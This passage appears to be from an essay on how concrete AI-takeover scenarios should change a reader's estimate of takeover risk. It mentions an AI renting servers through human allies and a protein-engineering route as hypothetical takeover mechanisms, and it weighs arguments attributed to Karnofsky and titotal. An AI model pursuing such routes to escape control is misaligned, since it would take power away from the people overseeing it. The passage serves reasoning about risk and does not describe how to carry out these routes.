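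A concrete example can still be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who had never thought of an AI renting servers through human allies should worry a little more after learning of this route to takeover. Hearing about it again with invented names and dates gives them no further reason to worry.

If an example raised someone's estimate of takeover risk, its failure should lower that estimate by about as much. A person who came to fear AI because of the protein story should worry less if the chemistry doesn't work, but someone who never believed that story and was convinced by Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AI workers has little reason to change their estimate. The same applies when a mechanism starts to look more plausible, so anyone who worried less after reading titotal's post should worry slightly more now that CBN's tools can place carbon atoms.
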